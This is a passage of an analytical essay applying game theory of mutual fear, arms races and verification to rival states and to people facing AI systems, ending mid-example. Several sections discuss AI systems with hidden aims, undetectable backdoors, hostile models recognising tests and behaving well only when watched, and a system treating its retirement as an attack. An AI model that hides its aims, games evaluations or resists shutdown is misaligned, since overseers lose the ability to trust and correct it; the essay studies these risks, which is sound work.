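The calculation assumes at the start that only hostile parties will attack, and a party that starts out more pessimistic may never reach the peaceful result. With all thresholds at 0.3, any starting estimate above 0.3 leads straight to 1, because in a stag hunt expecting war is as self-confirming as expecting peace. *Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum, which Jervis had discussed, about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the outcomes if Britain alone built a railway, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and it recommended building. It did not mention that neither might build.

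The chain can also restart if the parties are unsure about q. When π = 0.1 and q = 0.7, the corrected chain stops at 0.1, but Carlsson and van Damme's argument, described earlier, implies that both sides strike because they are uncertain about q. A party that estimates q above 0.9 strikes because of the base threat alone. A party with a slightly lower estimate has to allow for the chance that its opponent's is above 0.9, so it strikes too, and the same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates, down to 0.45. Small errors in estimating q thus produce the continuous range of thresholds that Liu's regress requires.

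### How a few aggressive governments start a general arms race

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found conditions under which a tiny chance of meeting an aggressor makes conflict certain, even though the parties know the rules of the game exactly. In their model, two governments decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons. The cost c of building, the gain μ from building alone and the loss d from being caught without weapons work as in the earlier stag hunt, except that each government has its own c, and the other knows only how likely each value of it is. c includes political and moral costs as well as money.

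Suppose arming costs a government c, gains it μ if the other government stays unarmed, and spares it a loss of d if the other arms, where d is larger than μ. A government with c below μ arms whatever the other does. A government with a higher cost would stay unarmed if it were sure the other would too. If it expects the other to arm with probability p, it does best to arm when c is below μ + p(d − μ).

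Suppose that μ is 0.1, d is 4, and c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3. Then 3.3% of governments always arm. A 3.3% risk of facing an armed rival while unarmed makes arming worthwhile for any government with a cost below 0.23, which raises the share that arms to 7.7%. At that level of risk, governments with costs of up to 0.40 arm too, and the share keeps rising, to 13%, 21%, 30%, 43%, 59%, 80% and finally 100%. Each government can foresee the whole sequence, so all of them arm at once. All of them, even the aggressive ones, would have preferred neither side arming to both sides arming.

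Baliga and Sjöström also worked out exactly when this happens. Let G(c) be the probability that a government's cost is c or less. If

G(c)·d ≥ c for every possible c

then an arms race is the only equilibrium, however small μ is. If the condition fails for some c, there is also an equilibrium with restraint, provided μ is small enough. To see what the condition means, take any government and suppose that all those with lower costs arm. The condition holds if this would always be enough to make the chosen government arm as well. It fails if governments that are quick to arm are sufficiently rare. If only 5% of governments had costs below 1, for example, one with a cost of exactly 1 would compare it with an expected loss of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and stay unarmed.

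This is the corrected recurrence in another form. In the example, the thresholds of the governments that don't always arm run evenly from 0 to about 0.74, so at every level of fear in that range some government is just willing to arm. The assumption hidden in Liu's regress can therefore be reasonable when each side knows very little about what arming would cost the other. If each could estimate the other's cost closely, the condition would fail and restraint would be possible.

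Some governments might never arm, even against an armed rival. In their later chapter on the Hobbesian trap, Baliga and Sjöström allowed for this by letting c exceed d, and derived a formula for where the spiral then stops. Keeping μ at 0.1 and d at 4 gives these results:

| Highest possible cost | Always arm | Never arm | Arm in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3% | 0% | 100% |
| 4.1 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 50% |
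| 5 | 2% | 20% | 9% |

A few governments that are certain not to arm can thus protect many others from the spiral, because the others have less to fear.

Openness on one side is also enough to stop suspicion from growing. Suppose one government's cost is publicly known and above 0.23, as it would be for 92% of governments in the first example. That government can stay unarmed, since it has to fear only the 3.3% that always arm. The other government knows this and, unless it is one of the 3.3%, has no reason to arm either.

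### When talking helps

It isn't obvious that two such governments could talk their way out of an arms race. Whatever it plans to do itself, each wants the other to stay unarmed, so each has a reason to claim peaceful intentions. Baliga and Sjöström proved that an arms race would be certain even if governments with low arming costs spoke aggressively and those with high costs spoke peacefully.

They did find a pattern of messages that works. It divides governments into normal ones, for which arming is costly, fairly tough ones, and very tough ones, which include all those that always arm. Normal and very tough governments send a conciliatory message, and fairly tough ones send a hawkish message. If both messages are hawkish, neither side arms, because a government that always arms would not have sent a hawkish message. If only one is hawkish, both sides arm. If both are conciliatory, normal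 governments stay unarmed and very tough ones arm.

Surprisingly, fairly tough governments choose to sound hawkish. They care most about matching what the other side does, and a hawkish message lets them learn what that will be. The message also identifies them, which removes the middle of the chain through which fear of very tough governments would have spread to normal ones.

Baliga and Sjöström's main result is that the chance of an arms race falls from one to almost zero if governments that always arm are rare enough, but they have to be very rare. With the numbers of the first example, where such governments make up 3.3%, the equations give only about a 50% chance that neither side arms. That chance is 78% if one government in 300 always arms, and 92% if one in 3,000 does. Normal governments also take a risk by trusting. In the first of these cases, there is a 23% chance that a very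 tough government arms against a normal one that believed its message. The arms race also remains an equilibrium, because governments can always ignore the messages they receive.

Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany pause naval building in 1913, but Germany refused and the race went on. In 1935 Hitler signed a treaty limiting his fleet to 35% of the British fleet, which he did not intend to respect. Baliga and Sjöström classify him as an insincere dove, the type that talk cannot expose. Talk also fails when a side would gain a lot by arming or attacking alone, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. The remaining option is a costly signal, an action that a hostile party would be unwilling to take.

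Talk can make matters worse when it comes from somebody who wants a conflict. In the later chapter, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in country A who knows how aggressive A's leader is and can make public statements. The extremist speaks out only when the leader is wavering. B then expects A to arm, so B arms, which makes A arm too. Silence also adds to B's fear, because A's leader may already be aggressive enough to need no encouragement. Neither country can ignore the extremist, because each expects the other to react. Both end up worse off than they would be without the extremist, even though everyone knows what the extremist wants.

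### Jervis's spiral and Schelling's multiplier

Jervis's spiral model is the security dilemma playing out openly over time, as each state takes the other's response to its own weapons as proof of hostility. Jervis thought such spirals happened partly because leaders did not understand them. Two leaders who both knew they were in a stag hunt ought to be able to hold back, but in Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments that understand the situation perfectly still arm because neither knows the other's costs.

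This requires a continuous range of types. The political scientist Andrew Kydd had modelled the spiral in 1997 with only two kinds of state, greedy and security-seeking. If greedy states are rare enough in such a model, security-seeking states have no reason to arm, and the fear spreads no further because, as with identical civilizations, there are no intermediate types to pass it on.

Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, the fear in his story of the householder and the burglar, is closer to Liu's chain because it develops in the minds of the two parties and may end before either acts. Schelling asked whether a small initial probability of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect as each side allowed for the other's fear. In his formal model, the initial probability comes from false alarms, since each side knows that a faulty warning might lead the other to attack by mistake.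 Baliga and Sjöström replace the faulty warning system with doubt about the other side's preferences. This changes the remedy, because reassurance can reduce doubt about what the other side wants but can't stop a warning system from giving false alarms.

The models also don't cover fear in general, because in all of them fear makes a party more aggressive. In the game of chicken, fear makes a party back down, and the same contagion then makes one side more cautious and the other bolder.

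### Simulated civilizations that think about each other

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated two civilizations that cannot communicate and that reason about each other to different depths. Each civilization's technology level rises along an S-shaped curve, and the range within which it can observe or attack grows with that level. At each step one of them, chosen at random, attacks, hides or does nothing. An attack always destroys a weaker target and fails against a stronger one.

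Being destroyed costs a civilization 1. Attacking costs a "selfish" civilization nothing and a "weakly universalist" one 0.1, which stands mainly for moral reluctance. A civilization at reasoning level 1 assumes that the other acts at random. One at level 2 assumes that the other is at level 1, and so credits it with aims and beliefs. In the most informative test, a strong civilization thinks that a weaker one may soon overtake it:

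| Reasoning of the strong civilization | Cost of attacking | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | Always attacks |
| Level 2 | 0 for both, and known | Always attacks |
| Level 1 | 0.1 | Attacks more often the surer it is of being overtaken |
| Level 2 | 0.1 for both, and known | Never attacks |
| Level 2 | 0.1, but it thinks the other's cost is as likely to be 0 as 0.1 | Attacks up to 23% of the time |

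The 23% has a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points, so on its own it would not rule out a rate close to zero. But the pattern was consistent across the sixteen combinations of beliefs that Kuusela and Roy tried. Attacks occurred in all eight where the strong civilization put its chance of being overtaken above one half, and in none of the eight where it put the chance lower. Doubt also made the weaker civilization hide more often, between 31% and 50% of the time, compared with at most 8% when it knew the other's cost.

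Deeper reasoning on its own eased the trap, although the title suggests that it makes the trap worse. A reluctant civilization at level 1 attacks because it takes its neighbour for a random actor, which might strike for no reason once it is strong enough. At level 2 it can work out that a reluctant neighbour would gain nothing by striking then, since the neighbour would be the stronger of the two and have nothing to fear. Attacks returned only when Kuusela and Roy added doubt about the neighbour's aims. This doubt requires deeper reasoning, because a civilization at level 1 doesn't think of its neighbour as having aims.

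The simulation's results agree with the corrected recurrence. In the simulation, a strike against a weaker target always succeeds, and a reluctant civilization treats striking as a tenth as bad as being destroyed. Striking is therefore worthwhile once the risk of later destruction exceeds about 10%. A neighbour known to be reluctant poses almost no risk, so the chain stops there. An even chance that the neighbour would attack freely raises the risk above the threshold for a civilization that expects to fall behind. The two cases have different base threats but the same depth of reasoning.

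The simulation is little help in understanding the mutual fear in Schelling's story, because only the stronger simulated civilization can ever attack successfully. That civilization fears a future shift in power, so its strike would be preventive rather than preemptive.

### Whether AI agents that reason further are safer

Each further level of reasoning about an opponent works like another round of the recurrence. It moves a party closer to the point where the chain settles, and whether that makes the party more or less dangerous depends on where it started. In the arms race example with costs of up to 3, a government that stops after three rounds expects only a 21% chance that its rival will arm and so avoids the spiral, while one that keeps reasoning becomes certain that its rival will arm. With costs of up to 5, the chain settles at 9%. A government that starts by treating its rival's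 choice as a coin toss puts the chance that the rival will arm at 41% after one round, 34% after two, and 9% in the end, so deeper reasoning makes this government less dangerous.

AI agents may be able to reason about each other's suspicions much further and faster than people can. This would make them more vulnerable than people to growing suspicion in a population where the level of suspicion that triggers an attack ranges down to zero, and less vulnerable where even the most nervous agents need a good reason to attack. If so, designers could do more for peace by ensuring that no agent attacks on slight suspicion, and that the other agents know this, than by limiting how far ahead agents think.

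A separate danger arises when one agent reasons more deeply than the other. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024) explains that, in the usual models of such reasoning, an agent cannot correctly infer the intentions of a deeper reasoner, and the deeper reasoner can manipulate it. An agent that knows it is the shallower reasoner has grounds to distrust even friendly behaviour, which keeps its estimate of the base threat high. People may one day be in this position with an AI system.

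The two sides may also disagree about π or the spread of thresholds, although the recurrence assumes that they agree on both. In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) study agents whose initial beliefs differ, using an AI system under evaluation as their example. They argue that the standard equilibrium concepts are often unrealistic in this setting, and propose that each agent instead respond to what it believes the other believes, level by level. A chain could then stop for a developer who thinks few systems are hostile, and collapse for a system that thinks its developer is easily frightened.

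Even without these complications, the regress may matter less between people and an AI system than the base threat does. A system that expects retirement or retraining already estimates r at near 1, so its estimate can hardly rise. The finding that openness on one side prevents contagion is encouraging, since developers can examine a system far more closely than it can examine them. But the finding also requires that few parties on the other side would strike regardless, and routine retirement violates that condition if the system regards retirement as an attack.

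The arms race model fits states competing over AI better when they are deciding whether to speed up their own programmes than when they are considering a strike on a rival's. Few governments would attack a nuclear power's data centres on a slight suspicion, so a chain of fear about strikes is unlikely to grow. Speeding up is less drastic, and governments know little about how much their rivals want a lead, so the level of suspicion needed to trigger it may well be as low as zero for some governments. Domestic politics can also lower this threshold. In a model that Baliga and Sjöström describe, a leader who would lose power only by being caught unprepared is more aggressive than either a secure dictator or the leader of a full democracy. But governments may also race without fearing each other. If being ahead in AI is valuable enough, μ is large, and each government would race even if it were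 sure that the other would not.

### Copies and near copies

Baliga and Sjöström assume that a government can't infer anything about its rival's costs from its own. They think this is reasonable for states, whose costs depend on factors like a leader's psychology or a country's access to nuclear material. The assumption is poor for two AI agents that are copies of the same model. If an agent has no wish to attack and can confirm that the other is an identical copy with similar instructions, it has strong evidence that the other has no wish to attack either. The base threat then falls towards zero, the thresholds coincide, and the chain stops at once.

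This reassurance is only as reliable as the claim to be a copy. Two instances of one model may be working for rival companies under opposing instructions, and their shared origin is then little evidence of what each has been told to do. An outsider may also have hijacked one of them, and any copy may malfunction, which raises the problem of Schelling's faulty warning system again. Dam (2026) points out in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that open networks of autonomous agents may also include parties that neither side has noticed, a possibility that models with a fixed set of players leave out.

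Reducing the base threat π almost to zero may not be enough either. If π were exactly zero, striking would never be the better choice against a copy that holds back, whatever the estimate of q, so mutual restraint would always be stable. But if π is 0.01, an agent that estimates q at above 0.99 should strike because of the base threat alone. When such estimates are possible and the two agents receive slightly different information about q, Carlsson and van Damme's contagion can start again, which makes both strike whenever q appears to be above 0.495. Lowering π from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that boundary only from 0.45 to 0.495. Near copies would gain more from sharing their information about q, because the contagion depends on each being unsure what the other has concluded.

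For people who face many copies of one system, a shared origin raises the chance that all of them are hostile. If each system has a 10% chance of being hostile and the systems are unrelated, about one in ten will be hostile, and the other nine may help to contain it. If they are all copies, there may be a 90% chance that none is hostile and a 10% chance that all of them are. Any single system is equally likely to be hostile in both cases, but the copies could all attack at once.

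## Whether intentions can be checked

Suspicion is unlikely to build up if a party can find out what its opponent wants. Liu's argument assumes that it can't, and changkun makes this precise: the probability that a civilization is hostile is the same before and after any message it sends. This is a very strong assumption if messages include acts as well as words, because some acts are much harder than others for a hostile party to imitate.

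### Cheap talk and costly signals

Suppose that 40% of civilizations are hostile, and that B announces that it comes in peace. B would say this whether it was benign or hostile, because it loses nothing by saying so and might persuade A to lower its guard. A therefore still puts the chance that B is hostile at 40%. If strikes succeed 70% of the time, the strike threshold is about 30%, so A attacks. Game theorists call a message like B's cheap talk. It can carry information only when different kinds of sender have reasons to say different things, as the governments in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model do.

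A costly signal is an act that a benign party will pay for and a hostile one will not. B might dismantle its long-range weapons while A watches. Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to B, whatever B's intentions are. Dismantling the weapons costs a benign B 2, because it is now a little less safe. It costs a hostile B 8, because it also gives up the conquests it was planning. A benign B comes out 3 ahead and a hostile one would end up 3 behind, so only a benign B disarms, and A can believe what it sees. Other costs give other results:

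| Cost to a benign B | Cost to a hostile B | Who sends the signal | Chance that a sender is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Both | 40% |
| 2 | 4 | Both | 40% |
| 2 | 8 | Only a benign B | 0% |
| 6 | 8 | Neither | No sender to judge |

A signal separates benign parties from hostile ones if a benign party loses no more by sending it than it gains from being trusted, while a hostile party would lose at least as much as it gains. Others will then take a failure to send the signal as proof of hostility, so they will misjudge any benign party that can't bear the loss.

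The weak point is that a hostile B may value trust more than a benign one does, because an opponent that trusts it is easier to attack. If trust were worth 9 to a hostile B, having to give up 8 to earn it would no longer deter B. Rewarding cooperation generously makes this problem worse. *Trust, Cooperation and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* describes a model in which a state that reliably rewards cooperation gives hostile states a strong reason to cooperate too. The state gets more cooperation in the short run but learns less about whom it is dealing with.

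An imperfect signal can still be useful. If 90% of benign parties send it and 20% of hostile ones do, the chance that a sender is hostile falls from 40% to about 13%, well below the 30% threshold. The signal meets that threshold as long as hostile parties send it less than 64% as often as benign ones. If strikes succeed 95% of the time, the threshold is 5%, and hostile parties must send it less than 8% as often. The evidence of good intentions therefore has to be much better where weapons are more effective. Both parties also need such evidence here, since a party that has reassured its opponent still faces a 40% chance that the opponent is hostile.

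### Whether peaceful states can recognise each other

Andrew Kydd argued in "Sheep in Sheep's Clothing" (1997) that states which want only security can usually make this known. A greedy state reveals its motives by how it treats minorities and weak neighbours, and by which arms it insists on keeping. In "Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation" (2000), he found that trustworthy parties can also reassure each other through deliberate gestures, if they will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

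The payoffs in the earlier tables show why this is plausible. A party in the stag hunt prefers peace to a successful surprise attack and will accept some risk for it, while a party with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would rather attack whatever the risk. If the first party holds back when it could well be attacked, it does something the second would not do in a single encounter. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a stronger version of the claim, in which peaceful states should always be able to find a gesture that sacrifices enough to be believed but is not too dangerous to make.

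Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, replied that gestures of reassurance are seldom safe, because they often leave a state more exposed to a rival that may be an aggressor. If attack has the advantage, a state that gives up offensive forces endangers itself. Montgomery argues that reassurance is no easier even in the best of Jervis's four worlds, where defence has the advantage and defensive arms look different from offensive ones. Greedy states buy defensive arms there too, because defence is the more effective use of money, so owning them doesn't show that a state is peaceful. A peaceful state has to make very large concessions to stand out. A state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offensive and defensive arms look different and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

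Two of Montgomery's cases are Soviet. Khrushchev cut the army by around two million men in the second half of the 1950s, but a country relying more on nuclear weapons could safely do that whatever it intended. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that 5,000 tanks would leave Eastern Europe, where an invasion of the West would have needed them.

Montgomery's objection matters less than it first appears when defence is strong, because strikes then seldom succeed. The strike threshold is therefore high, and states can tolerate a good deal of doubt about each other. The objection matters most when attack is easy, because states then badly need reassurance but can't safely give it. Rosato (2026) is even more pessimistic, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers are always in a security dilemma and almost always respond by competing. On this view, the end of the Cold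 War would have to be one of the rare exceptions.

### Weapons that reveal their purpose

If defensive arms look different from offensive ones, a state's purchases signal its intentions. Jervis thought this came close to abolishing the security dilemma, because peaceful states could recognise each other, would have warning when a neighbour began to buy offensive arms, and could agree to ban them.

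Offensive and defensive weapons are hard to tell apart. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thought this went too far, and proposed asking whether a weapon can keep an enemy out without being able to enter the enemy's land. Forts pass this test, and so does Russia's railway gauge, which its neighbours' trains could not use. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only at the stern, so that they could shoot at a pursuer but not start a fight.

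Even arms that appear defensive may support an attack. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would have to rethink their policies, because France could no longer come to their aid.

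AI chips do badly on Jervis's test. A data centre can't move, but what it produces can go anywhere, and the same chips can train a model to design medicines or to break into networks. The models are hardly better, since one that finds flaws in software can help people repair them or exploit them. Jervis's discussion of submarines suggests a further problem. A state could show that it had no plans for a nuclear first strike by giving up research into hunting submarines, but it needs that research to learn whether its own submarines are safe. Similarly, a government that gave up research into AI hacking couldn't learn whether its own systems were safe from it.

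Engineers might build the distinction into AI hardware, as Wilson wanted to do with the guns. Several proposals for AI treaties would limit how fast chips can exchange data, because chips need to exchange more data to train a large model than to run a finished one. Another proposal is hardware that runs only approved models. Jervis also observed that weapons which depend on surprise are nearly always offensive. By that standard, a hidden data centre is better evidence of a government's intentions than a large one.

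### What inspectors could find

Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma, in which even a deal that is good for both sides fails if neither can tell whether the other is keeping it.

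So far the US and Chinese governments have mostly made promises. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), they have agreed to hold a dialogue about "super intelligence" and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could prevent a war started by a false alarm, but it reveals little about either side's intentions. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Neither side has explained how this will work, and a government that planned to break the pledge would have been just as willing to make it.

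Weapons are also where inspection has the least to offer. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged which agreements states could check now and which they could check after five years of serious work:

| Agreement | Checkable today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool AI resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or chips | Yes, if the giver can tolerate some misuse | The same |
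| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These judgements rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss. The main obstacle is that whatever a state reveals to prove its compliance may also help its enemies. A data centre may hold military secrets, and a rival's monitoring device could be used to spy. States could reduce this risk by fitting data centres with simple recording hardware and sending the records to a separate facility that both sides have inspected. Computers there would check the records and report only whether the state has complied.

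Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of checks on projects that use thousands of chips for months. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices outside them that tap the network or measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. States could start on these three now, whereas a determined cheat could still get round the technical layers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors with access to data centres can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet.

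A data centre's power use is limited evidence of whether it is training AI. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three rules for telling training from other work, using 200 five-minute recordings of each of several known kinds of computer load. Five of the loads involved no training, but their power use rose and fell in the same rhythm as training, and every rule classed each of them as training at least 97% of the time. Two of the rules also missed roughly half the recordings of real training in which the chips worked out of step. A decoy can even perform all the calculations of a training run and discard the result, so a state could overwhelm inspectors with false alarms.

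All this concerns data centres that the inspectors know about. For hidden ones, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated how detection gets harder with size, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip:

| Size of site | What an observer could see | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | A 10-megawatt load, with cooling towers beside an oddly small building | Good, if nobody has disguised it |
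| 1,000 H100s | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | Much lower |
| 100 H100s | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very low |

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study, in which a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a government that tried hard could perhaps hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Public sources can link nearly 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

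A ban on research would be harder still to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and nobody can find every group of eight chips. Researchers are easier to watch, since perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher's 28 possible methods include sting operations, rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for their families. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, and they are far easier to copy and hide than people.

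How much these gaps matter depends on how sure a government needs to be. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is cheating. A clean result from a method that catches half of all cheats lowers this to 18%. Clean results from six such methods lower it to 0.7%, but only if the methods fail independently. If one loyal and frightened workforce can defeat all three methods that rely on people, those three count as little more than one method. An 18% chance of cheating would not justify an attack on a nuclear power, but it might well lead a government to start cheating too. An agreement to slow down therefore needs better inspection than an agreement not to attack.

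American and Chinese researchers have begun to work together on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn shared goals into claims that each can check, and how they might jointly develop tools that both trust. Even perfect tools would check conduct but not intentions, since a state can keep an agreement while planning to leave as soon as doing so benefits it.

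### Reading the intentions of an AI system

A developer has an AI system's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the system behaves, and can run it as often as it likes, so it seems much better able to check the system's intentions than a state is to check a rival's. But Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects ignorance to be a more likely cause of war between humans and AI systems than between states. Wars often start because the two sides disagree about who would win, and AI capabilities are hard to measure. People also can't see how the systems reach their decisions, and the systems may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report, capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

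Access to the weights does help. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, one team secretly trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and four other teams tried to discover what was wrong. The three that had the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. But all four knew there was something to find. Establishing that a system has no hidden aim is much harder, because researchers can identify only some of the concepts and steps a network uses. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, a dishonest trainer can give certain simple networks a hidden trigger that no practical inspection will find, even with access to the weights.

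The alternative is to watch what a system does in invented situations, which works less well if the system can tell they are invented. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed language models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have become much more capable since.

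Suppose that one system in ten is hostile, and that a test exposes 90% of the hostile systems that mistake it for a real situation. If none of them recognise the test, a system that passes has about a 1% chance of being hostile. If hostile systems recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test exposes only 18% of them, and a system that passes still has an 8% chance of being hostile. Good behaviour is cheap talk if the system recognises the test, but a costly signal if it doesn't, because a hostile system would then be passing up what looks like a genuine opportunity. Even then, a hostile system will behave well if it is patient enough to wait for a better opportunity.

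While an AI system runs only on its developers' machines, they would strike at even a low probability that it is hostile. An 8% chance may be well above that threshold, so they need strong evidence that the system is not hostile to hold back.

The AI system has far less evidence about its developers' intentions than they have about its own. It can't examine their brains, and they control most of what it sees. If they promise to treat it well in return for honesty, the promise may be part of a test, and the more often developers use realistic tests, the less reason the system has to believe a real offer. Records of kept promises would help, but developers could forge them.

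Some acts reduce the danger without revealing anyone's intentions. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights of every model it had publicly released. Storage is cheap, so a company with no concern for its models could make the same promise. But a system that believes the promise may have less reason to resist being switched off, whatever it thinks of the company's motives.

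### Programs that read each other

AI agents might avoid the problem by showing each other how they decide. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this case in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). Two players each write a program, and each program reads the other's text before making a single move. Tennenholtz's example program cooperates only if the two texts are identical.

With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, two players who both submit this program get 0 each. A player who submits a different program in order to strike is struck too and gets −2. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even in a single round, where it was otherwise impossible. Proof of good intentions could not have achieved this, because reassurance doesn't help in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. The programs reveal a rule for responding to the other side, and that rule removes the reward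 for striking.

Comparing texts is fragile, since one extra space is enough to cause a fight. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in 2019, which in plain English runs:

1. With a probability of 5%, hold back and stop.
2. Otherwise, run the other program, with this program as its opponent.
3. Do whatever the other program did.

The first line stops two copies from simulating each other forever. It gives each simulation a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 on average. The second line lets the program learn what its opponent would do without understanding how the opponent works. The third passes the answer back up the chain. When two copies meet, the last simulation holds back, the one above it copies that, and so on to the top, so both always hold back. If the opponent always strikes, this program still holds back 5% of the time, but the opponent gets −1.85 on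 average, much worse than the 0 it could have had by holding back.

This regress is like Liu's chain of suspicion, but it ends in peace because the last step is a decision not to attack. Mihály Bárász and colleagues got a similar result in 2014 with programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate.

Language models can already write programs for games in which players can read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models predict what given programs would do, then write programs that opponents could read and revise them over repeated games. Some of these programs cooperated, but others only maximized their own payoff or were written to deceive. Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, and an agent can also use it to present an ultimatum.

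However, the models wrote short programs and were not themselves open to inspection. A neural network has no line of code that specifies when it will attack. An agent could do what Oesterheld's program does and run its opponent's network in a simulation, but the network might behave differently if it detected the simulation, just as it might in a developer's test. Oesterheld's program avoids this problem because a simulated opponent receives exactly the same input as a real one. To achieve this with a working agent, a simulation would have to reproduce all its memories, its instructions and its connection to the outside world. Handing over the weights is also risky, because an opponent could search them for an input that disables the agent and every copy of it.

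Two agents could instead let a pair of short programs make one particular decision for them, such as whether to release a payment. Each agent can read the other's program and check that it controls the payment. But reading the programs doesn't show them what the agents' networks will do next, and the programs offer no protection if one agent can attack the other by another route.

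## Sudden gains in capability and striking before it is too late

In Liu's universe, a weak neighbour is still a threat, because a technological explosion could quickly make it strong. Its weakness is even a reason to attack now, since it will never be easier to destroy. Such a strike is preventive, whereas Schelling's householder, who fears being shot within seconds, would be firing preemptively.

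### How the technological explosion raises the threat

The base threat π has so far been a single given number. changkun builds it from two others. The first, p, is the probability that B is hostile now. The second, γ, is the probability that a B which is not hostile now turns into a lethal threat before A can next check on it. A is safe only if neither is the case, so

π = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − γ)

With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, π is 0.37. If strikes succeed 70% of the time, the strike threshold is about 0.3, so A attacks. Without the explosion, π would be 0.1 and A would wait. Proof that B is friendly doesn't help much, because π can't fall below γ.

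The formula counts B as a threat as soon as B can destroy A. It therefore assumes that whoever becomes able also becomes willing, which changkun acknowledges is a reading of the novel rather than something that follows from it. This assumption greatly affects the result. If B's intentions never change and B is currently too weak to hurt anyone, B will be dangerous later only if it is hostile and also makes the leap, which has a 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, chance of happening. If intentions are fixed, the explosion can make a weak neighbour as dangerous as a strong one with the same aims, but no more dangerous.

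The assumption has some support from changkun's second simulation, in which a civilization's capability occasionally jumps fivefold. Even with no hostile civilizations, the others struck 37% of those they found, because a strike on a much weaker target was almost sure to succeed and the attacker lost almost nothing by it. With the usual share of hostile civilizations the figure was 36%, and it fell to 18% when changkun removed the jumps. When capabilities were equal and never changed, nobody struck first, and 87% of newcomers survived their first hundred steps, compared with 13% when civilizations could grow. So strength can make a civilization willing to attack, but only when it would lose little by attacking.

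### War without suspicion

International relations scholars can explain preventive war without assuming hostility or doubt. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight at all, since war is destructive and there should always be some division of the prize that both sides prefer to fighting. He concluded that they fail to agree on one for two main reasons. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to make a binding promise to keep the bargain.

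The second reason is the commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains how a shift in power produces it. A side that is strong only for now will choose not to fight if the other side promises it enough concessions in return. Some of those concessions have to come later, when the other side is stronger and would rather not make them. If the shift is large and fast enough, the newly strong side is certain to want to break its promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, points out that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know it would be worthless.

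Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 1 a year for two years. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner takes the whole prize from then on. A would win with probability 0.7 this year, but only 0.1 next year.

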